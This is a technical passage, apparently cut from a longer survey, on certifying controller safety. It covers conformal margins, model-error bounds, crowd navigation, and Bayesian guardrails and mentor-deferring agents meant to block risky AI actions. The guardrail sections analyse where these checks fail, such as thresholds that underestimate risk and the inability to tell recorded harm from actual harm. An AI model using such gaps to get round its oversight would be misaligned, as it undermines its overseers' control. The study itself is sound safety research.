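| Tolerated risk δ | 1 step | 20 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 runs | 399 runs | 19,999 runs |
| 1% | 99 runs | 1,999 runs | 99,999 runs |
| 0.1% | 999 runs | 19,999 runs | 999,999 runs |

This method is impractical for very small risks. If each run lasts an hour and counts as one step, a risk of 10⁻⁸, the aviation and rail standard mentioned earlier, takes about 100 million runs, or 11,400 years of driving. In the 2025 formula for Gaussian processes, lowering the risk to 10⁻⁸ raises β only from 6.4 to 8.8 and requires no new data. The formula relies instead on assumptions about the unknown function and the noise, so a certificate with such a small risk is only as reliable as those assumptions.

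Lindemann and colleagues use the regions to steer a robot among pedestrians. To stay 0.5 m from a pedestrian's real position, the robot must stay 0.5 m plus the margin from the predicted one. If the pedestrian is in the middle of a passage 4 m wide, a point-sized robot can pass only if the margin is at most 1.5 m. Predictions for later steps are less accurate, so their regions are larger. Lindemann and colleagues warn that planning the whole route in advance may therefore be infeasible.

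Their controller therefore replans as it observes the pedestrians. This replaces long-range predictions with more accurate short-range ones, but the risk still has to cover every step of the mission, so T remains the mission's length however short each plan is.

### Scoring whole runs

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid dividing the risk by giving each run a single score, the largest of its weighted errors:

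score = max(α₁R₁, …, α_T R_T),

where R_t is the error at step t and α_t is its weight. If C is the conformal bound on the score, the margin at step t is C/α_t, and all T margins hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Calibration then takes 19 runs for a risk of 5%, whatever the number of steps.

Whole-run scores also make better use of a larger data set. With 399 runs and 20 steps, dividing the risk across the steps sets each step's margin to the largest of the 399 errors at that step, so a single outlier run can leave no certifiable action. With whole-run scores, the bound C is the 380th smallest score, so the 19 worst runs don't affect it.

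The reduction in the margins depends on how errors at different steps are related. If they are independent, and each region holds with probability 99.75%, all 20 hold with probability 95.1%, so dividing the risk makes the margins only slightly larger than a 95% guarantee requires. If the same runs go wrong at every step, all 20 regions hold with probability 99.75%, and the margins are larger than necessary. Prediction errors tend to persist from step to step, which favours whole-run scores. In case studies with pedestrians and the altitude of an F-16, Cleaveland and colleagues obtained much smaller regions with a whole-run score than by dividing the risk. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) adopts their score for the same reason.

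The weights matter because errors usually grow along a run. Suppose they typically rise from 1 cm at the first step to 87 cm at the sixteenth. With equal weights, the last step determines the score, and the margin is about 87 cm at every step. In the two-metre corridor, the band is then only 26 cm wide, even at the first step. With weights inversely proportional to the typical errors, the margin at the first step is about 1 cm and the band is 198 cm wide.

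Cleaveland and colleagues optimise the weights on runs kept separate from the calibration runs. Using the same runs for both would fit the weights to the calibration runs, and a new run's score would no longer be equally likely to have any rank among theirs. An engineer with 399 runs could use 100 for the weights and 299 for calibration, and the 14 worst of the 299 would have no effect on the margin.

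### What 95% means with few runs

The conformal guarantee of 95% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. Coverage is the share of future runs that stay within the margin, and for the set actually collected it can be higher or lower than 95%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that when the set contains few runs, coverage is much lower than 95% in a considerable proportion of cases.

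With 19 runs, the margin is the largest recorded error. It covers less than 90% of future runs if all 19 errors fall among the smallest 90% of possible errors, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. About one in seven engineers who follow the procedure correctly would therefore get a margin that fails more than twice as often as intended.

An engineer who wants to be 99% sure of at least 95% coverage needs 90 runs instead of 19 if the margin is again the largest error, because the number of runs n must satisfy 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.01. The largest of 90 errors is also likely to be larger than the largest of 19, so the extra assurance is likely to increase the margin and leave less room in the safe set.

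## When model error exceeds the tolerated risk

Some specifications accept a small probability of harm, the tolerated risk δ. If a world model predicts probabilities, an engineer can calculate the chance of a violation in the model and compare it with δ. The calculated chance can be too low, so the certificate again needs a margin, here subtracted from δ. If model error could make the calculated chance too low by more than δ, no plan can be certified, not even one that never fails in the model.

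### Measuring the error of a probabilistic model

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 to the corridor vehicle's next position being on the left, in the middle and on the right, while the real probabilities are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. The largest difference for any event is 0.05, so the distance is 0.05. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no possible outcomes in common.

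Now suppose that, from every state, the model's distribution for the next state is within ε of the real one. We can then simulate the model and the real system side by side so that they take the same step with probability at least 1 − ε. They stay together for T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. A violation can happen in the real system and not in the model only if the two have separated, so

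real risk ≤ risk in the model + 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

Bian and Abate (2017) prove this bound in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* and note that the added term is at most Tε. This term corresponds to the (1 − ε)ⁿ in Dalrymple and colleagues' reply about complex worlds.

The model's predicted risk must therefore be at most about δ − Tε, which is 10⁻⁴ − 1,000ε for δ = 10⁻⁴ and T = 1,000.

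| Error per step ε | Added risk over 1,000 steps | Risk the model may predict |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.00009 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0001 | Practically 0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | No certifiable plan |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.095 | No certifiable plan |
| 10⁻³ | 0.63 | No certifiable plan |

The feasibility limit is ε = δ/T, which is 10⁻⁷ here. If the vehicle updates ten times a second and must meet the aviation and rail standard of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

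Using the exact term instead of Tε hardly helps, because at the limit the two differ by only 0.005%. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) makes a similar improvement to a standard bound on errors in predicted reward. Its bound grows more slowly than the model error, but the saving is large only when the error is large, well past the point where a small δ can be certified.

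Total variation distance can be large even when the model's error in position is small. Suppose the real vehicle's position scatters around its average with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the model has the right scatter but an average that is off by 1 mm. The distance is then about 0.04, which is 400,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁷. Meeting the limit would require the model's average to be right to within 2.5 nanometres, even though a millimetre makes no difference in the middle of a corridor.

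Bian and Abate avoid some of this harshness by pairing each model state with similar real states that the specification treats alike. Paired states only have to lead to paired states again, except with probability ε. Similarly, an engineer can cover ordinary position errors with a distance margin and use ε only for the chance that an error exceeds that margin.

As a test, they divide the humidity in a toy weather model into 1,000 intervals and calculate the chance of two rainy days in a row within three days. The answer is 0.3654, with a stated error of at most 0.003, and the exact value is 0.3658. The true error is thus about a seventh of the bound. (By their own theorem, 1,000 intervals guarantee only an error of at most 0.006.)

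### A failure the model leaves out

For some systems the bound is exact. Suppose the vehicle always stays on the centre line in the model, so the predicted risk is zero. In reality, a wheel locks with probability ε at each step and throws the vehicle into the wall. The real risk over T steps is then 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. Bian and Abate use the same construction to prove that no smaller bound in terms of ε and T holds for every system.

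Such a failure is also hard to notice. Someone who watches a single run and guesses whether it came from the model or the real vehicle is right with probability ½ + ½d, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions over whole runs. For d = 10⁻⁴, this probability is 50.005%.

The rule of three is a statistical rule of thumb for how many runs without a failure are needed to rule out a given failure rate. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n. This is because an event of probability p does not occur in any of n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ᵖⁿ, which drops to 5% when pn is about 3.

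To show that the wheel locks in fewer than one step in ten million, the engineer needs 30 million steps without a locked wheel. After one million, ε could still be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁶, which would add 0.3% over 1,000 steps, thirty times the tolerated risk. If the wheel locks once during the test, the requirement rises to about 47 million steps.

The engineer could instead test whole runs without using the model. Showing that the risk is below 10⁻⁴ per run takes 30,000 runs without a failure, or again 30 million steps at 1,000 steps each. If the evidence about the model's error comes only from trials like these, using the model doesn't reduce the testing needed. With the model, however, the evidence can also apply to other routes and plans, as long as the tests covered the situations that arise there.

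The rule of three also bounds only the probability of the event the engineer is counting. Thirty million steps without a locked wheel don't show that the model and the vehicle agree to within 10⁻⁷ on the probability of every other event.

### What else the engineer may know

The limit of δ/T assumes that every step carries the full error and that every error may cause harm. An engineer who knows more about the errors can often justify a higher limit.

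Many runs end early. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) proves that the added risk is at most ε times the expected number of steps before the run reaches its goal or fails. If a delivery may take up to 1,000 steps but averages 20 in the model, the limit on ε rises from 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶.

The model may also be wrong only in certain places. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states a version of the simulation lemma, the standard bound that Lobel and Parr sharpened, in which the error is averaged over the states and actions that the controller visits in the model. This version applies to expected reward, but the same averaging works for the probability of a violation. If the vehicle spends 1% of its steps at a junction where the error is 10⁻⁵, and the model is exact everywhere else, the average error is 10⁻⁷. This just meets the limit,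 although the error at the junction is a hundred times the limit.

Knowing the physical effects of an error also helps. If only one locked wheel in a hundred leads to a collision, ε can be a hundred times larger. But that figure needs separate evidence, which by the rule of three means about 300 locked wheels without a collision.

Without such knowledge, further mathematics won't improve the bound much. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result to argue that improvements have to come from how engineers train the model.

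### Conditions that change after calibration

The same reasoning applies to the conformal margins of the previous section, which are valid only if deployment resembles the calibration runs. Here the calibration conditions correspond to the model, and the deployment conditions to the real system. Coverage is the probability of a single event, so it can fall by at most the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions.

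If the distance is 0.02, a margin with 95% coverage in calibration still has at least 93% in deployment. To keep 95% in deployment, the engineer has to calibrate for 97%, which takes at least 33 runs instead of 19. If the distance is 0.05 or more, the engineer would have to calibrate for 100%, which no finite margin guarantees. When the tolerated risk is 10⁻⁴, a distance of 10⁻⁴ is enough to require 100% coverage.

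Small differences from calibration also add up over a run. If each of 20 steps differs by 0.001, whole runs can differ by nearly 0.02.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that an engineer can reduce the loss in coverage by giving less weight to calibration runs that are less like the deployment. The loss is at most a weighted sum of total variation distances, so old or unrepresentative runs with low weights add little to it. But low weights also reduce the amount of evidence. If 99 runs each have a weight of 0.1, they count as 9.9 runs. A risk of 5% requires at least 19, so the margin is infinite.

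The distance is rarely available in practice. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), estimating it is impractical without the probability densities of both conditions. The distance can also badly overstate the loss of coverage. If the vehicle's errors are all half as large in deployment as in calibration, the distance may be large even though coverage has gone up.

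*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. A training method based on this distance reduced the coverage gap to 3.2 percentage points on six data sets, with prediction regions 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case approach. This is progress when the tolerated risk is 10% or 20%, but the remaining gap is 320 times a tolerated risk of 10⁻⁴.

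### Taking the worst plausible model

All these bounds require a figure for the distance between the model and reality. An engineer without one can keep many models and use the data to weight each of them.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) build a guardrail, a program that blocks an AI system's risky actions, from a set of models. Each model starts with a prior weight. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior weight, proportional to the prior weight times the probability the model gave to the data. Each model also predicts the probability that the proposed action will cause harm.

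Bengio and colleagues take the highest of these predictions among all plausible models, because a weighted average may be far too low if the true model has little weight. They rank the models from highest to lowest weight and count a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and those ranked above it.

Here is an example with five models.

| Model | Posterior weight | Fraction of the weight down to this row | Predicted harm |
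|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.2% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1% |
| D | 0.04 | 0.04 | 20% |
| E | 0.01 | 0.01 | 90% |

The weighted average is 1.9%. With α = 0.05, models A to C are plausible and the guardrail's estimate is 1%. The estimate rises to 20% with α = 0.02 and to 90% with α = 0.005. If the limit for a single action is 5%, whether the action passes depends only on the choice of α.

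The guarantee concerns the true model. Let p be its prior weight and q the chance of failure that the engineer accepts for the guarantee itself. If

α < q·p,

then with probability at least 1 − q, the true model remains plausible at every step, so the guardrail's estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

The proof uses the fact that, under Bayesian updating, the probability that the true model's weight ever falls below q times its prior weight is at most q. This holds even if the data come from an agent whose behaviour keeps changing. No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose the true model gives the first observation probability q, a rival that starts with nearly all the weight gives it probability 1, and the two make the same predictions from then on. If that observation occurs, the true model's weight drops to about q times its prior value and stays there.

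The condition on α is demanding. For α = 0.005 and q = 5%, the true model must have started with more than 10% of the weight, and the engineer can't check this without knowing which model is true. Bengio and colleagues also give a bound that needs no plausibility threshold. It is the largest product of a model's weight and its predicted harm, divided by q·p. In the table the largest product is 0.009, from model E. With q = 5% and p = 10%, the bound is 1.8, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

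A limit on each action is also weaker than a limit on the whole run. If the guardrail allows actions with an estimated risk of up to C, the total risk over T steps can be as high as q + TC. To keep the total risk within 10⁻⁴ over 1,000 steps, the engineer could set q to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and C to 5 × 10⁻⁸. With 1,024 models of equal prior weight, α would then have to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁸, so a model with a twenty-millionth of the weight could block an action.

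The theorem also assumes that the true model is among the candidates, that the guardrail can calculate the weights exactly, and that someone has supplied information about what counts as harm. As long as the records of harm are accurate, a model of recorded harm fits the data exactly as well as a model of actual harm, so the data give no reason to prefer the right one. The two models' predictions differ only when the recording fails.

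Bengio and colleagues have a simpler rule for independent observations from one fixed distribution, which takes its risk estimate from the model with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. The true model eventually outweighs all others, and from then on this estimate never understates the risk. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations this takes.

### Ten levers, one of them deadly

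Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated game with ten levers. Each lever has a known list of ten zeros and ones, and a hidden list of the same kind determines the rewards. A lever's average reward is the number of places where both lists have a one, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds the best lever's average, the machine explodes and the game ends, so pulling the best lever causes an explosion half the time.

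The agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible hidden lists, updates the weights after each pull and tends to choose levers with a high expected reward. A game ends after 25 pulls, or earlier if the guardrail rejects every lever, so an overcautious guardrail makes the agent lose its remaining rewards. Bengio and colleagues played 10,000 games for each setting.

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
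|---|---|---|
| Knows the hidden list | None for a small enough limit C, moderately many at C = 0.1 | The benchmark for the others |
| Average over all lists | None for small C, slightly more than the benchmark for larger C | Somewhat below the benchmark for larger C |
| Worst plausible list, α close to 1 | Many, often early | Low, because games end early |
| Worst plausible list, middling α | Similar to the average | Similar to the average |
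| Worst plausible list, α close to 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every lever |

The simpler rule for independent data was about as cautious as the worst-case guardrail with a small α, although the game breaks its assumptions.

At its best setting, the worst-case guardrail did about as well as a plain average in this game, and the agent earns little at the setting where the theorem protects it. With a prior weight of 1/1,024 on the true list, the theorem guarantees that the estimate is high enough in at least a fraction 1 − 1,024α of cases, which is vacuous for any α above about 0.001. The estimates were high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the less dangerous levers. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of the best lever.

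Some of the lost reward is unrelated to model error. A lever whose average is 2 below the best explodes on 2.3% of pulls. That is within a 10% limit for a single pull, but the chance of at least one explosion over 25 pulls is 44%. To keep the risk for a whole game below 10⁻⁴, a lever would need an average at least 5 below the best. Most games have no such lever, so in those games even a guardrail with access to the hidden list would have to reject every lever.

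### Comparing an action with silence

Later proposals apply the idea to advanced AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI", a system designed to explain and predict rather than act. It could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that an output violates at least one plausible interpretation of the safety specification. This is stricter than checking each interpretation separately. If 20 interpretations each had an independent 1% chance of being violated, the estimate would be about 18%.

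Under the proposal, the guardrail also rejects questions about scenarios to which it assigns almost zero probability, because its conditional probabilities are unreliable there. A system could therefore lose its certifiable actions just by reaching an unfamiliar situation.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) replaces the fixed limit with a comparison. Its guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold α compared with giving none. If α is 0.1, the guardrail allows an answer to raise the risk of harm from 0.01% to about 0.011%, or from 10% to about 10.9%.

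A fixed limit of 1% would block every answer in the 10% case, including harmless ones, because the risk of staying silent already exceeds the limit. The comparison avoids this but allows larger absolute increases in risk when the situation is already dangerous. The engineer has to set α low enough to allow for errors in the estimates, and a separate limit covers the added risk of a whole deployment. LawZero, the organisation developing the Scientist AI, describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions and addresses only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals.

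### An agent that can ask for help

The lever game ended when the guardrail rejected every action. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) give their agent a mentor (a person or a trusted program) that can choose an action in its place.

Their agent selects world models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward among those models. With β = 0.9 and the weights in the table of five models, it would consider A, B and C. A larger β makes the agent more pessimistic.

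To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random according to their weights, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn in that world. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive amount. It also defers if the highest worst-case reward it can get from any policy is zero, the lowest possible value. In that case every policy earns nothing in some plausible model, which is the closest thing here to no certifiable action.

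Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking approaches zero. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen class, the engineer can set β high enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never causes the event for the first time. The engineer doesn't have to know which event to worry about. But the true world must again be among the candidate models, and the calculation is intractable in general.

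*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains why an agent needs some outside help when mistakes are permanent. An untried action could lead to a very good outcome or to disaster, and without further assumptions the agent can't tell which. Even with help, performance can improve slowly. The paper's bound on total shortfall grows with the number of steps T as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where n is the number of dimensions of the problem. Halving the bound on average shortfall per step therefore takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about 4 million times as many in ten.

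*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the pessimistic agent. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long series of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose. Whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

This agent averages over its models, and a larger L makes it more cautious. If it assigns probability p to receiving −L forever and otherwise expects a reward of 1 forever, its expected reward is 1 − p(L + 1). The mentor therefore takes over when p reaches 2/(L + 1). This threshold is about 2% for L = 100, and lowering it to 10⁻⁴ requires an L of about 20,000.

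Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has done so. They also bound how far the agent falls short of the best mentor, which Cohen and Hutter did only in the limit of infinite time. But the bound applies to a sum of squared shortfalls that cannot exceed T, and it contains the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). It is therefore vacuous for the first 2 × 10¹⁴ steps when L = 100, and for the first 10²⁸ steps when L = 20,000.

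The agent also hands control to its mentors at random times to learn from them. These handovers become rarer but longer. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step, then under the published schedule a mentor controls about 70% of steps around step one million, and still about a quarter around step one billion.

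## Whether an empty set means that no safe action exists

If a method finds no certifiable action, either the method is too cautious or no controller can keep the machine safe. An engineer needs to know which, because a better analysis solves only the first problem. The second requires stronger motors, better sensors or a looser specification.

The answers can be very different for the vehicle in the two-metre corridor. Suppose it is on the floor that multiplies its distance from the centre line by 1.2 per step, and each step adds an error of up to 1 cm. By the horizon formula, a plan with fixed commands is certifiable for only 16 steps. Whatever the commands are, the possible positions at step 17 span 2.12 m, which is wider than the corridor.

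Now suppose the vehicle measures its position before each command and always aims for the centre line. As in the wider hall earlier, the steering then only has to cancel the latest error, which the floor here increases from 1 cm to 1.2 cm. A motor that can move the vehicle 1.2 cm per step therefore keeps it in a strip 2 cm wide forever.

Both calculations use the same floor, walls and error bound. The first is correct, since no fixed list of commands is safe for 17 steps, but it doesn't cover controllers that respond to what they measure.

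### Where the excess caution comes from

Ignoring future corrections is often the simplification that rules out the most safe actions. Many methods also replace a complicated set of possible states with a simple shape that contains it, which adds states the machine can never reach. In the comparison by Ji and colleagues, boxes around round error sets were enough to rule out every input.

The overestimate can grow with every step. Suppose an error in two coordinates starts somewhere in an upright square that extends 1 cm to each side of zero, and rotates by 45 degrees per step without growing. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright square around it extends 1.41 cm to each side. If the method keeps only this larger square, it needs a still larger one after the next rotation. The bound grows by a factor of 1.41 per step and passes 1 m at step 14, although the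 true error never exceeds 1.41 cm. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. A method that rotates the square along with the error avoids it completely.

Another simplification is to let the error take a new worst value at every step. Consider a vehicle that overcorrects, so that each step takes it to the other side of the centre line at 0.9 times its previous distance. Its steering also adds a constant but unknown offset of up to 1 cm at each step. If the method allows a different error at each step, the error can change sign with each swing, and the bound on the vehicle's distance from the centre line levels off at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 cm. Because the actual offset is constant, a vehicle that starts on the centre line never gets more than 1 cm away from it.

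Knowing that the error is constant doesn't always help. On the floor that multiplies distances by 1.2, errors do the most harm when they are all in the same direction, so a constant error is already the worst case for a plan with fixed commands.

Probabilistic certificates can require larger margins than necessary because of how they divide the tolerated risk. *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2017) surrounds each obstacle with a "shadow", a region that contains the whole obstacle with probability at least 1 − ε. If the robot's path touches none of the shadows, the risk of a collision is at most the sum of the ε values.

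Suppose the tolerated risk is 1% and there are ten obstacles. An equal division allows 0.1% for each. If one obstacle's 0.1% shadow blocks the path but its 0.5% shadow doesn't, an equal division rejects the path. But if the other nine obstacles are so far away that even their 0.01% shadows don't reach the path, the total risk is at most 0.59%, and the path is certifiable. Axelrod and colleagues find such a division automatically by growing each shadow until it almost touches the path.

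As with risks divided over the steps of a run, adding up the obstacles' risks overstates the total only slightly if their errors are independent, but it can overstate the total greatly if a single sensor fault shifts all the obstacles' estimated positions at once.

A method can also fail because it considers only one fixed rule. Suppose a technician may have connected the vehicle's steering backwards, so a command of u moves it by either u or −u. A rule that steers back by K times the deviation then multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − K or 1.2 + K. Whatever K is, one of these factors is at least 1.2, so no such rule is certifiable for both connections.

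A controller that can change its rule solves this. It starts at the centre line and gives a test command of 2 cm. With an error of up to 1 cm, the vehicle moves between 1 and 3 cm to one side, and the controller can tell from the direction how the steering is connected. It then needs at most 3.6 cm of steering to bring the vehicle back, and 1.2 cm per step to keep it near the centre.

Certifying a controller that responds to observations is harder than certifying a fixed path. Axelrod and colleagues require the controller's total lifetime risk to stay below the limit for every possible sequence of observations, not just on average. They also require the robot to have a safe path available at all times.

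### The freezing robot

In robotics, the best-known case of an empty set that depends on the model is the freezing robot problem, which Trautman and Krause (2010) describe in *Unfreezing the robot*. When a robot moves through a crowd and its surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, even though people walk through the same crowd without much trouble.

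A simple predictor assumes that each person keeps walking at the same speed, and the region where each person might be grows with every step until the regions cover the whole floor. This growing uncertainty seemed to be the obvious cause of the empty set, so researchers built better models of individual walkers, or held the predicted uncertainty at a small constant value because the robot would replan anyway.

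Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that better prediction can't solve the problem. Suppose the planner knows exactly where everyone will walk. If these paths don't depend on what the robot does, each additional person takes up part of a fixed floor area, and the robot has to find its way through the rest. As the crowd grows, the best remaining path gets worse without limit. Uncertainty makes this worse, because the robot also has to avoid places where people might be. Better predictions therefore let the robot move through denser crowds, but it will still freeze if the crowd is dense enough.

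For example, suppose three people, each 50 cm wide, walk abreast and evenly spaced towards a robot in a passage 2 m wide. They leave four gaps of 12.5 cm. The robot is 40 cm wide, so it can't fit through any of them, however well it predicts each person's path. But if the person on the left moves 12.5 cm to the left, the one in the middle 25 cm to the right and the one on the right 12.5 cm to the right, the four gaps become a single gap of 50 cm and the robot can pass.

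People make room for each other in this way all the time, so Trautman includes it in the prediction. His model starts with a separate probability distribution for each person's path and for the robot's. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair of walkers at every time step,

1 − α exp(−d²/2h²),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they keep and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if they are in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at 3h. The most probable combinations are therefore those in which everyone gives way a little. The planner finds the most probable one, and the robot follows its own part of it.

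In Trautman's model, the robot has no priority. If a person doesn't make room, new observations soon outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that people will give way to whatever the robot does, because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous.

### What happened in real crowds

Trautman first tested the model on a video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In each of ten runs, the planner received the start and goal of a real pedestrian who had walked through the crowd. A comparison planner used separate predictions in which nobody reacted. Distances are in pixels, and 13 pixels is roughly the width of a person's shoulders. The averages below come from the thesis's results for each run.

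| | Average path length | Average closest approach | Closest approach in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 378 | 21 | 11 |
| Cooperative planner | 370 | 23 | 12 |
| Noncooperative planner | 403 | 28 | 8 |

The noncooperative planner usually went around the outside of the crowd, and in one run it still came closer to somebody than any pedestrian did. But the people in the video could not react to a planner. They had already made room for the pedestrian whose start and goal the planner used, so the test shows that the cooperative planner predicted the gap, but not that a crowd would make room for a robot.

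Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a Caltech cafeteria in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a robot crossed 6 m of floor among people getting lunch. If the robot came within 1 m of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

The noncooperative planner was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs. A cooperative planner that assumed a single known destination for each person was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs, and one that allowed for several possible destinations was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs. The noncooperative planner also allowed for several destinations, so cooperation mattered more than a better model of each person. The noncooperative planner tended to move the robot slowly along the walls to avoid the crowd, but the robot could not steer precisely enough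 to do this safely.

The threefold difference between 63% and 19% probably overstates the benefit, because more of the noncooperative planner's runs took place in dense crowds. If the better cooperative planner had faced the same mix of crowds, with its failure rate at each density unchanged, it would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs, still only half the noncooperative planner's 63%. In the densest crowds, above about 0.8 people per square metre, both planners failed almost every time.

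A third planner only drove straight ahead and chose the fastest speed at which it predicted no collision. It was always safe, but it did not move when crowd density exceeded 0.55 people per square metre. Human operators using a remote control were also always safe, and they got through denser crowds.

The cooperative planner found paths because it used a different world model, in which people make room. A certificate based on that model would hold only if they do, and a planner that is unsafe in 19% of runs is far from certified. For a planner that must stay safe even if nobody reacts, freezing can be correct.

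Planning for everyone at once also takes a lot of computation. If a robot can pass each of n people on either side, it has 2ⁿ ways through the crowd, or 1,024 for ten people. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) speeds up the search by dividing the possible joint movements into free regions. According to the paper, the division contains feasible solutions only if the planner generates it dynamically, so a planner with a fixed division could also freeze because its division contains no feasible solution.

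### A limit on learning unknown dynamics

For some problems, mathematicians have proved that no controller of any kind can succeed. The bounds by Trodden and colleagues are of this sort, but they assume that the engineer knows the dynamics apart from a disturbance. Xie and Guo asked in 2000 what a controller can do if it has to learn the dynamics while it runs. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, describes their result for the system

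y(t + 1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t + 1).

Here y is a single number the controller measures, u is the control, w is a bounded disturbance and f is an unknown function. The engineer knows only a limit L on the slope of f over long distances.

If the controller knew f, it could cancel it with u = −f(y), and the slope would not matter. Without this knowledge, the critical value is

L = 3/2 + √2 ≈ 2.91.

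Below the threshold, a single feedback law keeps y bounded for every f in the class. At or above it, for every feedback law there is some f in the class that makes y grow without bound.

A simplified calculation without the disturbance shows where the number comes from. Every step reveals the value of f at one state. At a new state, the controller in the proof uses the value at the nearest state it has visited, which can be wrong by up to L times the distance between the two states. The controller aims for the middle of the range it has visited so far, which leaves equal room on both sides.

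Let B be the width of that range and d the amount by which the latest state extended it. The next state can land Ld from the middle, which extends the range by another

Ld − B/2.

If the extensions grow by a factor z at every step, their sum B approaches z/(z − 1) times the latest one. The growth can then continue only if

L = z + z/(2(z − 1)).

The right-hand side is smallest at z = 1 + 1/√2, where it equals 3/2 + √2. If L is below this minimum, no growth factor z satisfies the equation.

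Suppose the range is 1 wide and the latest extension was also 1. With L = 3, the next extensions can be 2.5, 5.75, 12.6 and 26.9, and the ratio of each extension to the previous one approaches 2. With L = 2.5, they can be 2, 3.5, 5.5, 7.75, 9.5, 9.1 and 3.6, after which the next state lands inside the range.

By then the range is 42 times as wide as at the start. This still satisfies the theorem, which requires only that y stay bounded. A controller that must stay in a particular safe set may therefore fail at slopes well below 2.91. The theorem also places no limit on the size of the control, and it assumes that f never changes, so what the controller learns remains true.

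The engineer often knows more than a slope limit, however. If f has a known shape and only one coefficient is unknown, the controller can handle much faster growth. Guo reports that when f is an unknown coefficient times a known function that grows like the b-th power of y, and the noise is random and Gaussian, a controller succeeds exactly when b is below 4. Without noise, one measurement would normally be enough to determine the coefficient, and a controller could succeed for any b.

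More unknown coefficients make the problem harder. A term in y³ alone has b = 3 and is controllable, but adding a y² term with its own unknown coefficient makes the system uncontrollable. This follows from Guo's test for sums of powers with separate unknown coefficients. In this case, the system fails the test if z³ − 3z² + z + 2 is negative anywhere between 1 and 3. The polynomial is about −0.09 at z = 1.8, so no controller can keep the mean square of y bounded.

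Extra state variables also lower the limit. If the next state depends on the last two states and only the slope L is known, Guo's condition rules out every controller once L reaches about 1.8. Whether controllers exist for all smaller slopes was still unknown when he wrote his survey. Li and Shi (2017) study networks of such systems in *Feedback Capacity over Networks* and find that the limit is (3/2 + √2) divided by the largest total weight of the links into any node. If that largest total is 3, as when a node has three incoming links of weight 1, the limit is about 0.97.

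### When the effect of the control is random

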